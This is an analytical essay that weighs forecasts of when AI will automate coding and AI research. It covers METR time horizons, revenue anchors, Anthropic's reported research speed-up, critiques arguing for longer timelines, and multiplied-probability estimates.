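The doubling time also relies on Anthropic's surveys, in which the reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The extra speed, meaning the part above 1x, therefore doubled about 3.6 times, or about once every two months. This estimate was lengthened to 3.5 months because Anthropic's latest model was above the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

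Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If they always report triple the actual extra speed, a reported 4x is really 2x, but the estimated doubling time is still correct. If their exaggeration has grown over time, the estimated doubling time is also too short.

This table shows how long the model takes to reach 20x from mid-August 2026 with different inputs. The 8-month column illustrates a slower trend.

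| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 23 months (July 2028) | 33 months (May 2029) | 53 months (end of 2030) |
| 2x | 15 months (November 2027) | 21 months (May 2028) | 34 months (June 2029) |
| 4x | 9 months (May 2027) | 13 months (September 2027) | 21 months (May 2028) |

The doubling time has a large effect because it multiplies the whole result. The milestone level matters less because the formula takes its logarithm. In the project's full model, the uplift at the milestone is 32x, and using that figure instead of 20x delays the arrival date by less than four months.

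Suppose a forecaster considers all nine combinations equally likely. The Automated Coder arrives by the end of 2027 in three of them (33%), by the end of 2028 in six (67%) and by the end of 2029 in eight (89%). Arrival by the end of 2029 is therefore "highly likely", but only if the trend holds. If the forecaster also sees a 25% chance that the trend breaks and delays arrival past 2029, the probability of arrival by the end of 2029 falls from 89% to 67%.

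### The project's forecasts

The full AI Futures Model runs many simulations with different inputs. It also allows AI to speed up AI research, so progress can accelerate before the milestone, while slower growth in computing power or staff can hold it back. Each forecaster then adjusts the output for whatever they think the model leaves out. These are their median dates for an Automated Coder:

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
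|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The August forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible. Kokotajlo's 80% interval runs from January 2027 to April 2030, Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. The three forecasters share a model and most of their evidence, yet their intervals span about 3, 23 and 43 years. Kokotajlo considered an Automated Coder highly likely by 2030, whereas Halstead, after allowing for model error, did not reach 80% probability until January 2035. In November, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier again because of new evidence about the speed of AI research.

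### The time-horizon anchor

One input to the full model is how capable an AI system must be to count as an Automated Coder. This requirement is measured in "effective compute", the computing power used in training adjusted for improvements in software. The project calls each way of estimating the requirement an anchor. Until August its only anchor was METR's time horizon, which is how long a task AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time the task takes a person. METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. An AI model with a 50% time horizon of five hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person five hours.

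The estimated growth rate depends on the period measured. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Eight more doublings would take 4.6 years at the historical rate and 3 years at the 2025 rate. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5, partly because new models had stayed on the faster trend.

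The same multiple of human time can also add very different amounts of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and a trend that includes the easy stretch may overstate how fast AI was improving. This matters less for the latest models, whose horizons are many hours long, because Fithian found a close to linear relationship outside that stretch.

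A benchmark also reveals little about how much better models are getting once they can do nearly all its tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or more than a year of progress at 4 months per doubling. METR has since added much longer tasks, but the full title of its November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

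### What time horizon would automate coding?

In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of about 3 years, while Lifland thought it would need one of about 125 years. If the horizon keeps doubling every 5.5 months, it will reach Lifland's requirement about two and a half years after Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo cut his requirement to 1 year the following April because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

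It's hard to settle on a figure because an AI can be very good at long tasks of one kind and poor at others. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt expected AI to have a 50% horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and don't need many new ideas. He still put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit less than 30%. On that view, even a horizon of decades on such tasks would not show that AI could replace a company's engineers.

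In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark extrapolations with OpenAI's and Google's data on real research work inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if both horizons doubled every 4 months, real work would lag the benchmark by about 20 months. Naam argues that the internal horizon is growing much more slowly, which would make the lag longer. The size of the gap is uncertain, because Naam inferred the METR horizons from a separate capability index and some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But the gap is still a good reason not to read a benchmark horizon as the length of job that an AI can take over.

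The AI Futures Project argued in December that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so AI's time horizon must become infinite at some point. An exponential trend never becomes infinite, but a superexponential one, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, can. If the first doubling takes 5 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before, the time horizon becomes infinite after 5/(1 − 0.9), or 50, months.

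The choice between these curves can shift the forecast by years. Switching to a pure exponential, with Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, moved his December forecast for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. With a 4-month doubling time, the exponential version gave 2030.

A physicist who commented on the AI Futures Project's December post objected that an AI can be superhuman with a finite horizon. A software engineer might do ten years of actual engineering in a career, so 80% reliability on ten-year tasks would exceed what one person could achieve. The project defended the superexponential trend with a simple model in which AI starts a task ahead of people but gains less from extra time, so people eventually overtake it. Once AI also gains more from extra time, people never catch up, and its horizon is effectively infinite. But the project accepted that someone could reasonably combine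 an exponential trend with a lower required horizon. That concession is sensible because the shape of the trend and the required horizon can offset each other, and present data don't determine either.

Another commenter pointed out that METR tested models with fairly basic supporting software. Better tools for splitting up work and catching errors could let a model with a shorter measured horizon do the job. The project considered this a valid reason to lower the required horizon somewhat, though METR had since tested other setups.

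### The revenue anchor

The simplest revenue forecast extends AI companies' revenue until it makes up most of the world economy. In December the AI Futures Project started from revenue of about $20 billion a year, which was growing 4.1-fold annually. Revenue would have to grow 5,000-fold to reach $100 trillion, which would take about six years at that rate, putting the date around the end of 2031. If revenue only doubled each year, it would take just over twelve years.

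The August version is more careful. It links revenue to capability instead of the date, so a slowdown in data-centre construction also slows the revenue forecast. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. Each forecaster guesses how much revenue a leading company would have when it first reached the Automated Coder milestone.

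But revenue depends on more than capability. A company can also earn more by raising its margins or moving computing power from research to customers. In the comments on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, the project noted that straight-line growth would take Anthropic to $100 billion a year by the end of 2026 and OpenAI to $60 billion. The forecasters found it hard to imagine Anthropic so far ahead when it had less computing power. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but by August they were using a median of five- to sevenfold because they expected growth to slow soon.

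### How much does it mean that the anchors agree?

In August, all three anchors gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Lifland and colleagues called this "a somewhat encouraging sign", and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident. He had guessed the inputs without calculating the dates they implied, so the agreement surprised him.

Agreement among the three anchors is some evidence that none is badly wrong, but they are far from independent. The same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his uplift inputs. Each anchor estimates only how capable an Automated Coder must be. All three dates then depend on the same model of when companies will reach that level, so if that model overestimates future computing power, all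 three will be too early.

Statistics can show how much this matters. If three estimates have errors of the same typical size σ, and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ × √((1 + 2ρ)/3)

Averaging cuts the typical error by 42% if the errors are independent (ρ = 0), but by only 7% if their correlation is 0.8. Nobody has measured the correlation here, but it is probably high because the estimates share authors and a model, so their agreement justifies only a little extra confidence.

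### What has to continue

All these forecasts depend on AI companies continuing to get more computing power, money, electricity and data. The AI Futures Project sees a significant chance that growth in these inputs will slow soon as companies reach the limits of chip production, investment, energy and recruitment. If the doubling time in the simple uplift model rose from 5 months to 10 after the first year, the milestone would move from May 2028 to about February 2029, because the first 12 months would provide 2.4 doublings and the remaining 1.85 would take 18.5 months.

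The full model already includes some slowing of this kind. When the project rebuilt it in December, the date for a "superhuman coder", a slightly harder milestone than the Automated Coder, moved from January 2027 to December 2031 with Lifland's inputs. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff accounted for about one year of the five-year delay, and the computing power needed for experiments for another. About two years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before the milestone, partly because further improvements get harder to find. The last year came from updated estimates of other inputs. Better modelling had generally changed the forecasters' views more than new data had.

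Before his April forecast, Kokotajlo thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. AI companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and they couldn't keep that up once it took most of their training budget. His April forecast instead used a faster trend than before. Growth might still slow, but the change in his forecast shows how hard it is to predict when a known limit will begin to slow it.

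The project's rule of thumb is that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. METR's data begin in 2019, so the rule supports extrapolation into the early 2030s but gives little reason to trust a forecast for 2050.

The forecasts also depend on progress in coding carrying over to other work. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks in METR's November report that require more judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

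A weak link of this kind could delay the later milestones considerably. In *AI Takeoff*, the LessWrong user ronbodkin (2026) adapted the project's November model so that AI improved more slowly at judging whether experimental results would hold up in real use, by 0.5 standard deviations a year instead of 3. This moved the date for Top-Expert-Dominating AI from June 2027 to February 2029. Both the 0.5 figure and the idea that judgment will improve as fast as everything else are assumptions rather than measurements.

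### The case for longer timelines

Ege Erdil, formerly of the research group Epoch AI, co-founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. He accepts that AI is improving quickly. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, his main disagreement with Lifland is about whether benchmarks are a meaningful proxy for human-level AI.

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) preferred to extrapolate the revenue of the chipmaker NVIDIA, because it includes sales to most buyers of AI chips and the company publishes it every quarter. He estimated that remote-capable jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States and roughly $20 trillion worldwide, and used the worldwide figure as the revenue threshold for his milestone, the full automation of remote work. With steady exponential growth, NVIDIA's revenue would reach that threshold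 in 7–8 years, or about 2032–2033, close to the late 2031 date from the AI Futures Project's simple revenue extrapolation.

Erdil's median was nonetheless about 20 years, because he expected growth to slow. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since 2000. NVIDIA's revenue had grown in a straight line since early 2023, and extending that line would put the arrival date centuries away, which he thought was too pessimistic. In his middle path, the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling, so each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, seven doublings take 26 years, compared with 7 years at a constant rate. In Kokotajlo's superexponential curve, by contrast, doublings get shorter.

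He gave several reasons to doubt that AI research could escape such a slowdown by automating itself:

- A researcher's job is messier than writing code and interpreting results, so it may not be much easier to automate than remote work in general.
- Research needs experiments and data as well as ideas. Multiplying the number of AI researchers without more computing power could soon stop helping.
- Many important software improvements work only at large scale, so software progress may depend on growth in computing power.

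Running the AI would also take a lot of computing power. Computers are vastly faster than people at arithmetic, but Erdil put their advantage at less than tenfold on tasks where an AI has to act for itself, such as online research. He expected that automating all remote work would at first take at least as much computing power as the brains of the people who do it. He estimated that all of NVIDIA's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 could perform about 4 × 10^21 operations per second, which matches the brains of only about 4 million people at 10^15 operations per second each. If chips kept getting cheaper at the existing rate and the world spent $10 trillion a year on them, computing power would reach about ten times that of all human brains in 20 years.

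Erdil admitted that his arguments against self-accelerating software were "not very strong". He estimated about a 30% chance that remote work would be fully automated within ten years, and about a 10% chance that software progress would become ten times faster in the same period without much more computing power. The brain comparison seems even weaker, because estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain and companies could automate the most valuable work first.

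The modellers agree that bottlenecks exist but expect AI to overcome them. Kokotajlo argued in December that deep learning had repeatedly got past supposed limits, though he took seriously AI's need for far more data than people need and its limited ability to keep learning on the job. He doubted that either would prevent the automation of AI research. He thought larger versions of current systems might be enough if they trained on many more long tasks and learned from the experience of all their deployed copies. The automated researchers could then work on the remaining limits. But if messy research work requires the missing abilities, AI can't automate the research that is supposed to supply them.

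The two sides have since moved closer. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, in *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025), Erdil and his Mechanize co-founder Tamay Besiroglu expected AGI in 2045 or later. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil, by then at Google DeepMind, gave 2040 as his median for full automation. He put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert arriving before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Even a critic of trend models now gives very early arrival a substantial probability, though he is far from considering it highly likely.

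## Does the speed-up of AI research make arrival in 2027 likely?

Trend forecasts assume that whatever has driven progress so far will continue. In November 2026, forecasters got evidence that progress at one leading company had sped up, and that AI was probably the main cause. The strongest current argument for near arrival starts from that evidence and makes five claims:

1. Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to.
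2. Most of the speed-up comes from AI helping with the research.
3. The speed-up will continue and grow, because better AI helps to build better AI.
4. A leading company will therefore have a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.
5. That system will soon build Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which matches or beats the best people at nearly every cognitive task.

### How much faster is Anthropic improving its models?

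Most of the evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two or three METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. The news site Bot Mutiny reports in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) that they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

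The main measure, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 a year afterwards, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR put the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

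METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only "well-specified tasks", which have clear goals and checkable results. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it's unclear how well the finding applies to messier work. METR also warned that Anthropic's models were nearing the maximum score on many benchmarks, and that the earlier period might have been unusually slow.

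Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. METR's conclusion still deserves more weight than the published numbers alone justify, because its staff saw the removed evidence, though they wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

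METR seems to have done more than repeat Anthropic's view. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

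How surprising the doubling was depends on what people had already noticed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's documents had already included speed-up estimates of at least 1.5x and about 1.7x. From public models alone, someone could still argue that there had been a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and no lasting change in the trend, but the scores of unreleased models made that harder to believe. However, the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

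Anthropic's progress on such tasks has very likely sped up, since even the lowest of METR's alternative estimates is above 1. A doubling is much less certain.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but said this was substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but Anthropic removed the evidence for that too.

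From these figures, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical pace. A simple calculation gives about the same answer. A total of 1.9x is 0.9 above the old pace, and AI's 80% share of that increase is 0.72, which makes 1.72x. If the total were only 1.3x, AI alone would bring the pace to 1.24x.

To have that effect, AI would have to speed up researchers by much more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Models improve through more training compute and better software, and AI assistance mainly affects the software. If each supplied half of past progress, software would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Software research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, where the two matter equally, tripling the pace of software research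 with the same computing power takes nine times the labour.

This can be written as a formula. Let S be the overall speed compared with the historical pace, and C the amount of experiment compute compared with its trend. Then

labour uplift needed = (2S − 1)² / C

| Overall speed | Uplift needed if experiment compute is on trend | Uplift needed if it is double the trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 2.6x | 1.3x |
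| 1.4x | 3.2x | 1.6x |
| 1.9x | 7.8x | 3.9x |
| 3x | 25x | 12.5x |

Cotra put the uplift needed today at around 10x, because faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic's staff reported a similar uplift in informal Slack polls, which they answered with emoji. The figure reached 12x in October.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli largely accepted METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but later changed his mind. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a likely rival explanation for the speed-up is experiment compute, the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experiment compute, and a company has good reason to give its researchers more of it when they become more productive. Using a model by Greenblatt, Tadepalli calculated that experiment compute at twice its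 trend level would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. Cotra's simpler version of the model gives 1.21 times.

He also thinks the reported uplift is implausibly high. He calculated that if AI made every researcher 7 times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. His numbers fit a rule in which doubling everyone's speed is worth as much as quadrupling the staff, because people who work in parallel get in each other's way. Seven times the speed is then worth 49 times the staff, so one in 49 of the researchers, with the models, could do as much as all of them without the models.

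When OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's compute, to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. The headcount answer implies that the newest models are worth having 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as many people. Tadepalli takes the square root of that number to infer an uplift of about 1.3x, which would speed up overall progress by only 1.10x to 1.12x. He expects the true figure to be higher, but not by much.

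That comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the two figures have different baselines. The 1.3x is the gain since GPT-5.2, which was already a useful assistant, while METR's baseline predates October 2025. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI was speeding up research engineering by about 1.4x at the start of 2026. If GPT-5.2 provided a speed-up of that size, the total is now about 1.8x (1.4 × 1.3). OpenAI's researchers might also get less from AI than Anthropic's do.

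Even so, 1.8x is far below 12x, and there are good reasons to distrust the staff polls. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research considered even a 4x uplift very unlikely, if it means that staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Tadepalli wrote his explainer in eight hours instead of a working week, and could easily have reported a 5x uplift based on that one job.

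An uplift of 1.8x and twice the usual experiment compute would give an overall speed of about 1.45x in Cotra's simple version. This fits METR's estimate of 1.4x for all developers, but not its estimate of 1.9x for Anthropic. So those who disagree about the cause of the acceleration also partly disagree about its size. AI probably accounts for a large part of the acceleration, and METR's staff had better data than anyone outside. But the 80% figure is a guess, and a share nearer half is plausible.

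### Will the speed-up feed on itself?

How the pace of research changes next depends on what caused the speed-up. An AI company can double the share of its computing power that goes to experiments, but it can't do so many times before it has to buy more chips. If much of the speed-up came from such a shift, the pace may fall back. But if it came from AI's contribution to the research, each new model can help build the next one faster.

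Even then, progress accelerates only if each round of improvement raises research productivity by more than it raises the difficulty of the next round. Suppose each round makes research 30% more productive but the next round 20% harder. The next round then takes 1.2/1.3, or 92%, as long as the last, and progress accelerates. With the two percentages swapped, it takes 108% as long, and progress slows. Cotra notes that AI's uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year.

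Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind this finding. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers described "signs of life", which suggested to them that it might soon be able to.

Tadepalli sees Google DeepMind's recovery as evidence against a runaway lead. Six months earlier, its best public model was far behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI, but its Gemini 4 models have since largely closed the gap. If better internal models were now the main source of progress, a company with weaker ones should have fallen further behind. This evidence is suggestive at best, since Google has a great deal of computing power and Tadepalli accepts that its internal models are probably still behind.

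### How forecasters got from the speed-up to 2027

In November, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

| Method | Main assumption | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Extend AI's gains in research taste in a straight line | The recent pace continues, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Uplift grows exponentially and the reports are accurate | Mid-2028 |
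| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | The recent trend continues | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capability index | Each point keeps adding more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
| A toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Software progress can keep accelerating without more chips | Some time in 2027 |
| The project's full model, limited to simulations that match METR's estimate | The model is otherwise right | February 2027 |

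The straight-line method is the most interesting of these because it gives 2027 without assuming that progress will feed on itself, so doubting that feedback isn't enough to dismiss the forecast. But the method does depend on how good AI's research taste already is. In the median simulation of the filtered full model, AI already matched a typical researcher in September 2026. That is an inference from the pace of progress, and it is in tension with METR's finding about what AI can't yet do on its own.

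Most of the methods also rely on Anthropic's data in some form, so if Anthropic is unusual or its benchmarks are misleading, several of the dates will be wrong for the same reason. The uplift method gives the latest date even though it uses staff reports that probably overstate the uplift.

All the forecasters nevertheless concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher was likely to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the earliest dates, had given a Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

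### What should a forecaster do after such a miss?

Lifland and colleagues wrote in a note to their August forecasts that they felt "somewhat more confident" because their methods and evidence had improved. Yet the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November.

A 4% chance is odds of 1 to 24. To raise it to 50% for a forecaster who really believed it, METR's finding would have to be 24 times as likely if the true figure is 1.7x or more as it would be otherwise. It is doubtful that the finding is such strong evidence, because METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3x. If the finding were ten times as likely, the chance would rise from 4% to 29%.

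METR's figure of 1.7x fits the August model poorly, which suggests that either the figure is too high or the model is wrong. The filtered version of the model assumes that both are right. It keeps only the few simulated futures that match the 1.7x, and those futures follow the same equations as the ones it discards. Its date of February 2027 therefore leaves out the possibility that something those equations don't describe caused the acceleration. The date moved later when the forecasters also required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2x in May.

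They don't seem to have fully accepted the February date, since their overall forecast is only for some point in 2027. They looked for errors in the model's inputs and structure but reached no strong conclusions about what had gone wrong. Until the cause is known, the miss should both move the forecast earlier and widen its range. A feedback loop that the model underestimates would bring the milestone sooner, while a temporary boost from experiment compute would put it later than the filtered model predicts.

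The group's reading of the evidence had already changed quickly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared real progress with AI 2027, their scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. In February they found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July at about 75%. In November they estimated that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The November estimate measures something different from the earlier figures, so they can all be right, but a few more months of data could change the group's assessment again.

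Tadepalli thinks people are now updating too quickly, while Mowshowitz thinks many of them should have updated months earlier, when the companies were already describing much the same thing. Both could be right about different people. Greenblatt's forecast of 1.15x to 1.3x needed a large correction, but someone who had already accepted the companies' estimates had little reason to update.

### From AI research to everything else

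A Superhuman AI Researcher would be better than people at one kind of work, AI research. The argument for a quick next step is that it could do years of this research in a short time, and some of the research would produce systems good at everything else. Mowshowitz expects this to happen quickly. The AI Futures Project's model makes a similar assumption by treating Top-Expert-Dominating AI as a further stage of the same research.

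The forecast depends on a very fast step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027 and a 50% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives before 2028, and assumes that the second can come only after the first. Then 50/70, or 71%, of the futures with a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 must also include Top-Expert-Dominating AI by the end of that year. If the researcher arrives in July, that leaves less than six months.

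METR's assessment is almost irrelevant to whether this is realistic. Tadepalli points out that people who expect long timelines often accept that AI could automate AI research, and doubt only that AI would soon afterwards surpass humans in general. Their main reason is that AI would still need data from other fields, which more AI research might not supply. It can take years to find out whether a litigation strategy or a drug works, whereas a coding test takes seconds. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but hasn't studied it closely.

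A superhuman researcher might find ways to learn from much less data, as people do. But nobody has observed a comparable case, so there is no trend to extrapolate. In the modified model described earlier, slower improvement in AI's practical judgment was enough to delay this milestone by 20 months, and the available evidence does little to show whether such a delay is realistic.

### Where forecasters stand

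Forecasters who have all moved their predictions earlier since METR's report still disagree, partly because they are predicting different events. Mowshowitz collected several of their views in November. Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI safety, warned that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Someone can give that warning while thinking a takeover fairly unlikely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, which is a later date, but superintelligence is a harder milestone than the Superhuman AI Researcher.

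| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | How probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027, with no substantial deliberate slowdown | "Likely" |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | Under 50%, but not far under |
| Mowshowitz | Something close to a Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028, if nobody slows down | Would be surprised, but not shocked, if it hadn't arrived |
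| Tadepalli | Superintelligence | 2027 | Not likely |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 | Expects it |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Within 6–12 months | Possible |

Whether a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely to arrive in 2027 depends mostly on how far a forecaster trusts METR's reading that AI is driving a lasting doubling of progress. If the chance of arrival is 85% when that reading is right and 20% when it is wrong, a forecaster who is 54% sure of it gets to 55%, the bottom of "likely" on the American intelligence scale. To reach 80%, the bottom of "highly likely", they would have to be 92% sure. The redactions and the dispute over experiment compute make that much confidence very hard to justify, so "likely" is defensible but "highly likely" isn't. An even chance, close to Mowshowitz's view, seems about right.

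The present evidence doesn't support calling Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 "likely", because that also requires the last step to take only months. Of the arrival claims in the table, Mowshowitz's for the end of 2028 comes closest to "highly likely". It allows another year, includes systems that are only close to the milestone, and assumes that nobody slows the researchers down.

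## Does multiplying the necessary steps show that near arrival is improbable?

Every forecast of near arrival needs several things to go right in a row. Someone who expects Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, for example, needs a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive first and then a very fast next step. A sceptic can turn this into an argument by listing every event that has to happen, estimating the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying. For three events,

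P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The equation is always true. The disputes are about whether the listed events are necessary and whether people can estimate their conditional probabilities.

### An estimate of 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* for an Open Philanthropy essay contest. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. They define "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, with a limit of $25 for the equivalent of an hour of human work. They list ten events that would all have to happen by 2043 to reach this milestone.

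| Event | Probability, given the earlier events | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
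| Delay caused by AI itself doesn't | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't | 70% | 0.47% |
| A pandemic doesn't | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression doesn't | 95% | 0.40% |

An event "derails" progress only if it delays the milestone past 2043, so a war or depression that sets progress back a year or two may not count. For example, the paper puts the chance of a depression over twenty years at about 10%, but the chance that one derails progress at only 5%.

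The five technical and economic steps multiply to 1.1%, and the five derailment factors to 38%. Removing the derailment factors therefore raises the estimate from 0.4% to 1.1%. On these numbers, even a reader who was certain that no war, pandemic, depression, regulation or AI-caused delay would interfere should consider the milestone extremely unlikely by 2043. The low estimate comes mostly from the technical and economic steps. The cost step alone reduces it by a factor of 6.25, compared with about 2.7 for the five derailment factors combined.

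The probability also depends heavily on the deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put it at 41% by 2100, so they thought the milestone was hard to reach in twenty years but far from impossible given more time.

### What the cost and learning steps assume

The 16% for running costs comes mostly from a comparison with the brain. The authors guessed that a brain does the equivalent of 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second, and that an early AGI might need anything from 10^16 to 10^25. They then averaged the chance that enough computing would be affordable over that range.

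All of NVIDIA's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 were equal to about 4 million brains on Erdil's figure of 10^15, mentioned earlier, but only 4 to 40 brains on the figure of 10^20 to 10^21. AI systems running on a fraction of those chips were already doing tasks that take skilled people about an hour, and doing them for many customers at once. This suggests that the higher figure is a poor guide to how much computing power AI needs, at least for work on a computer.

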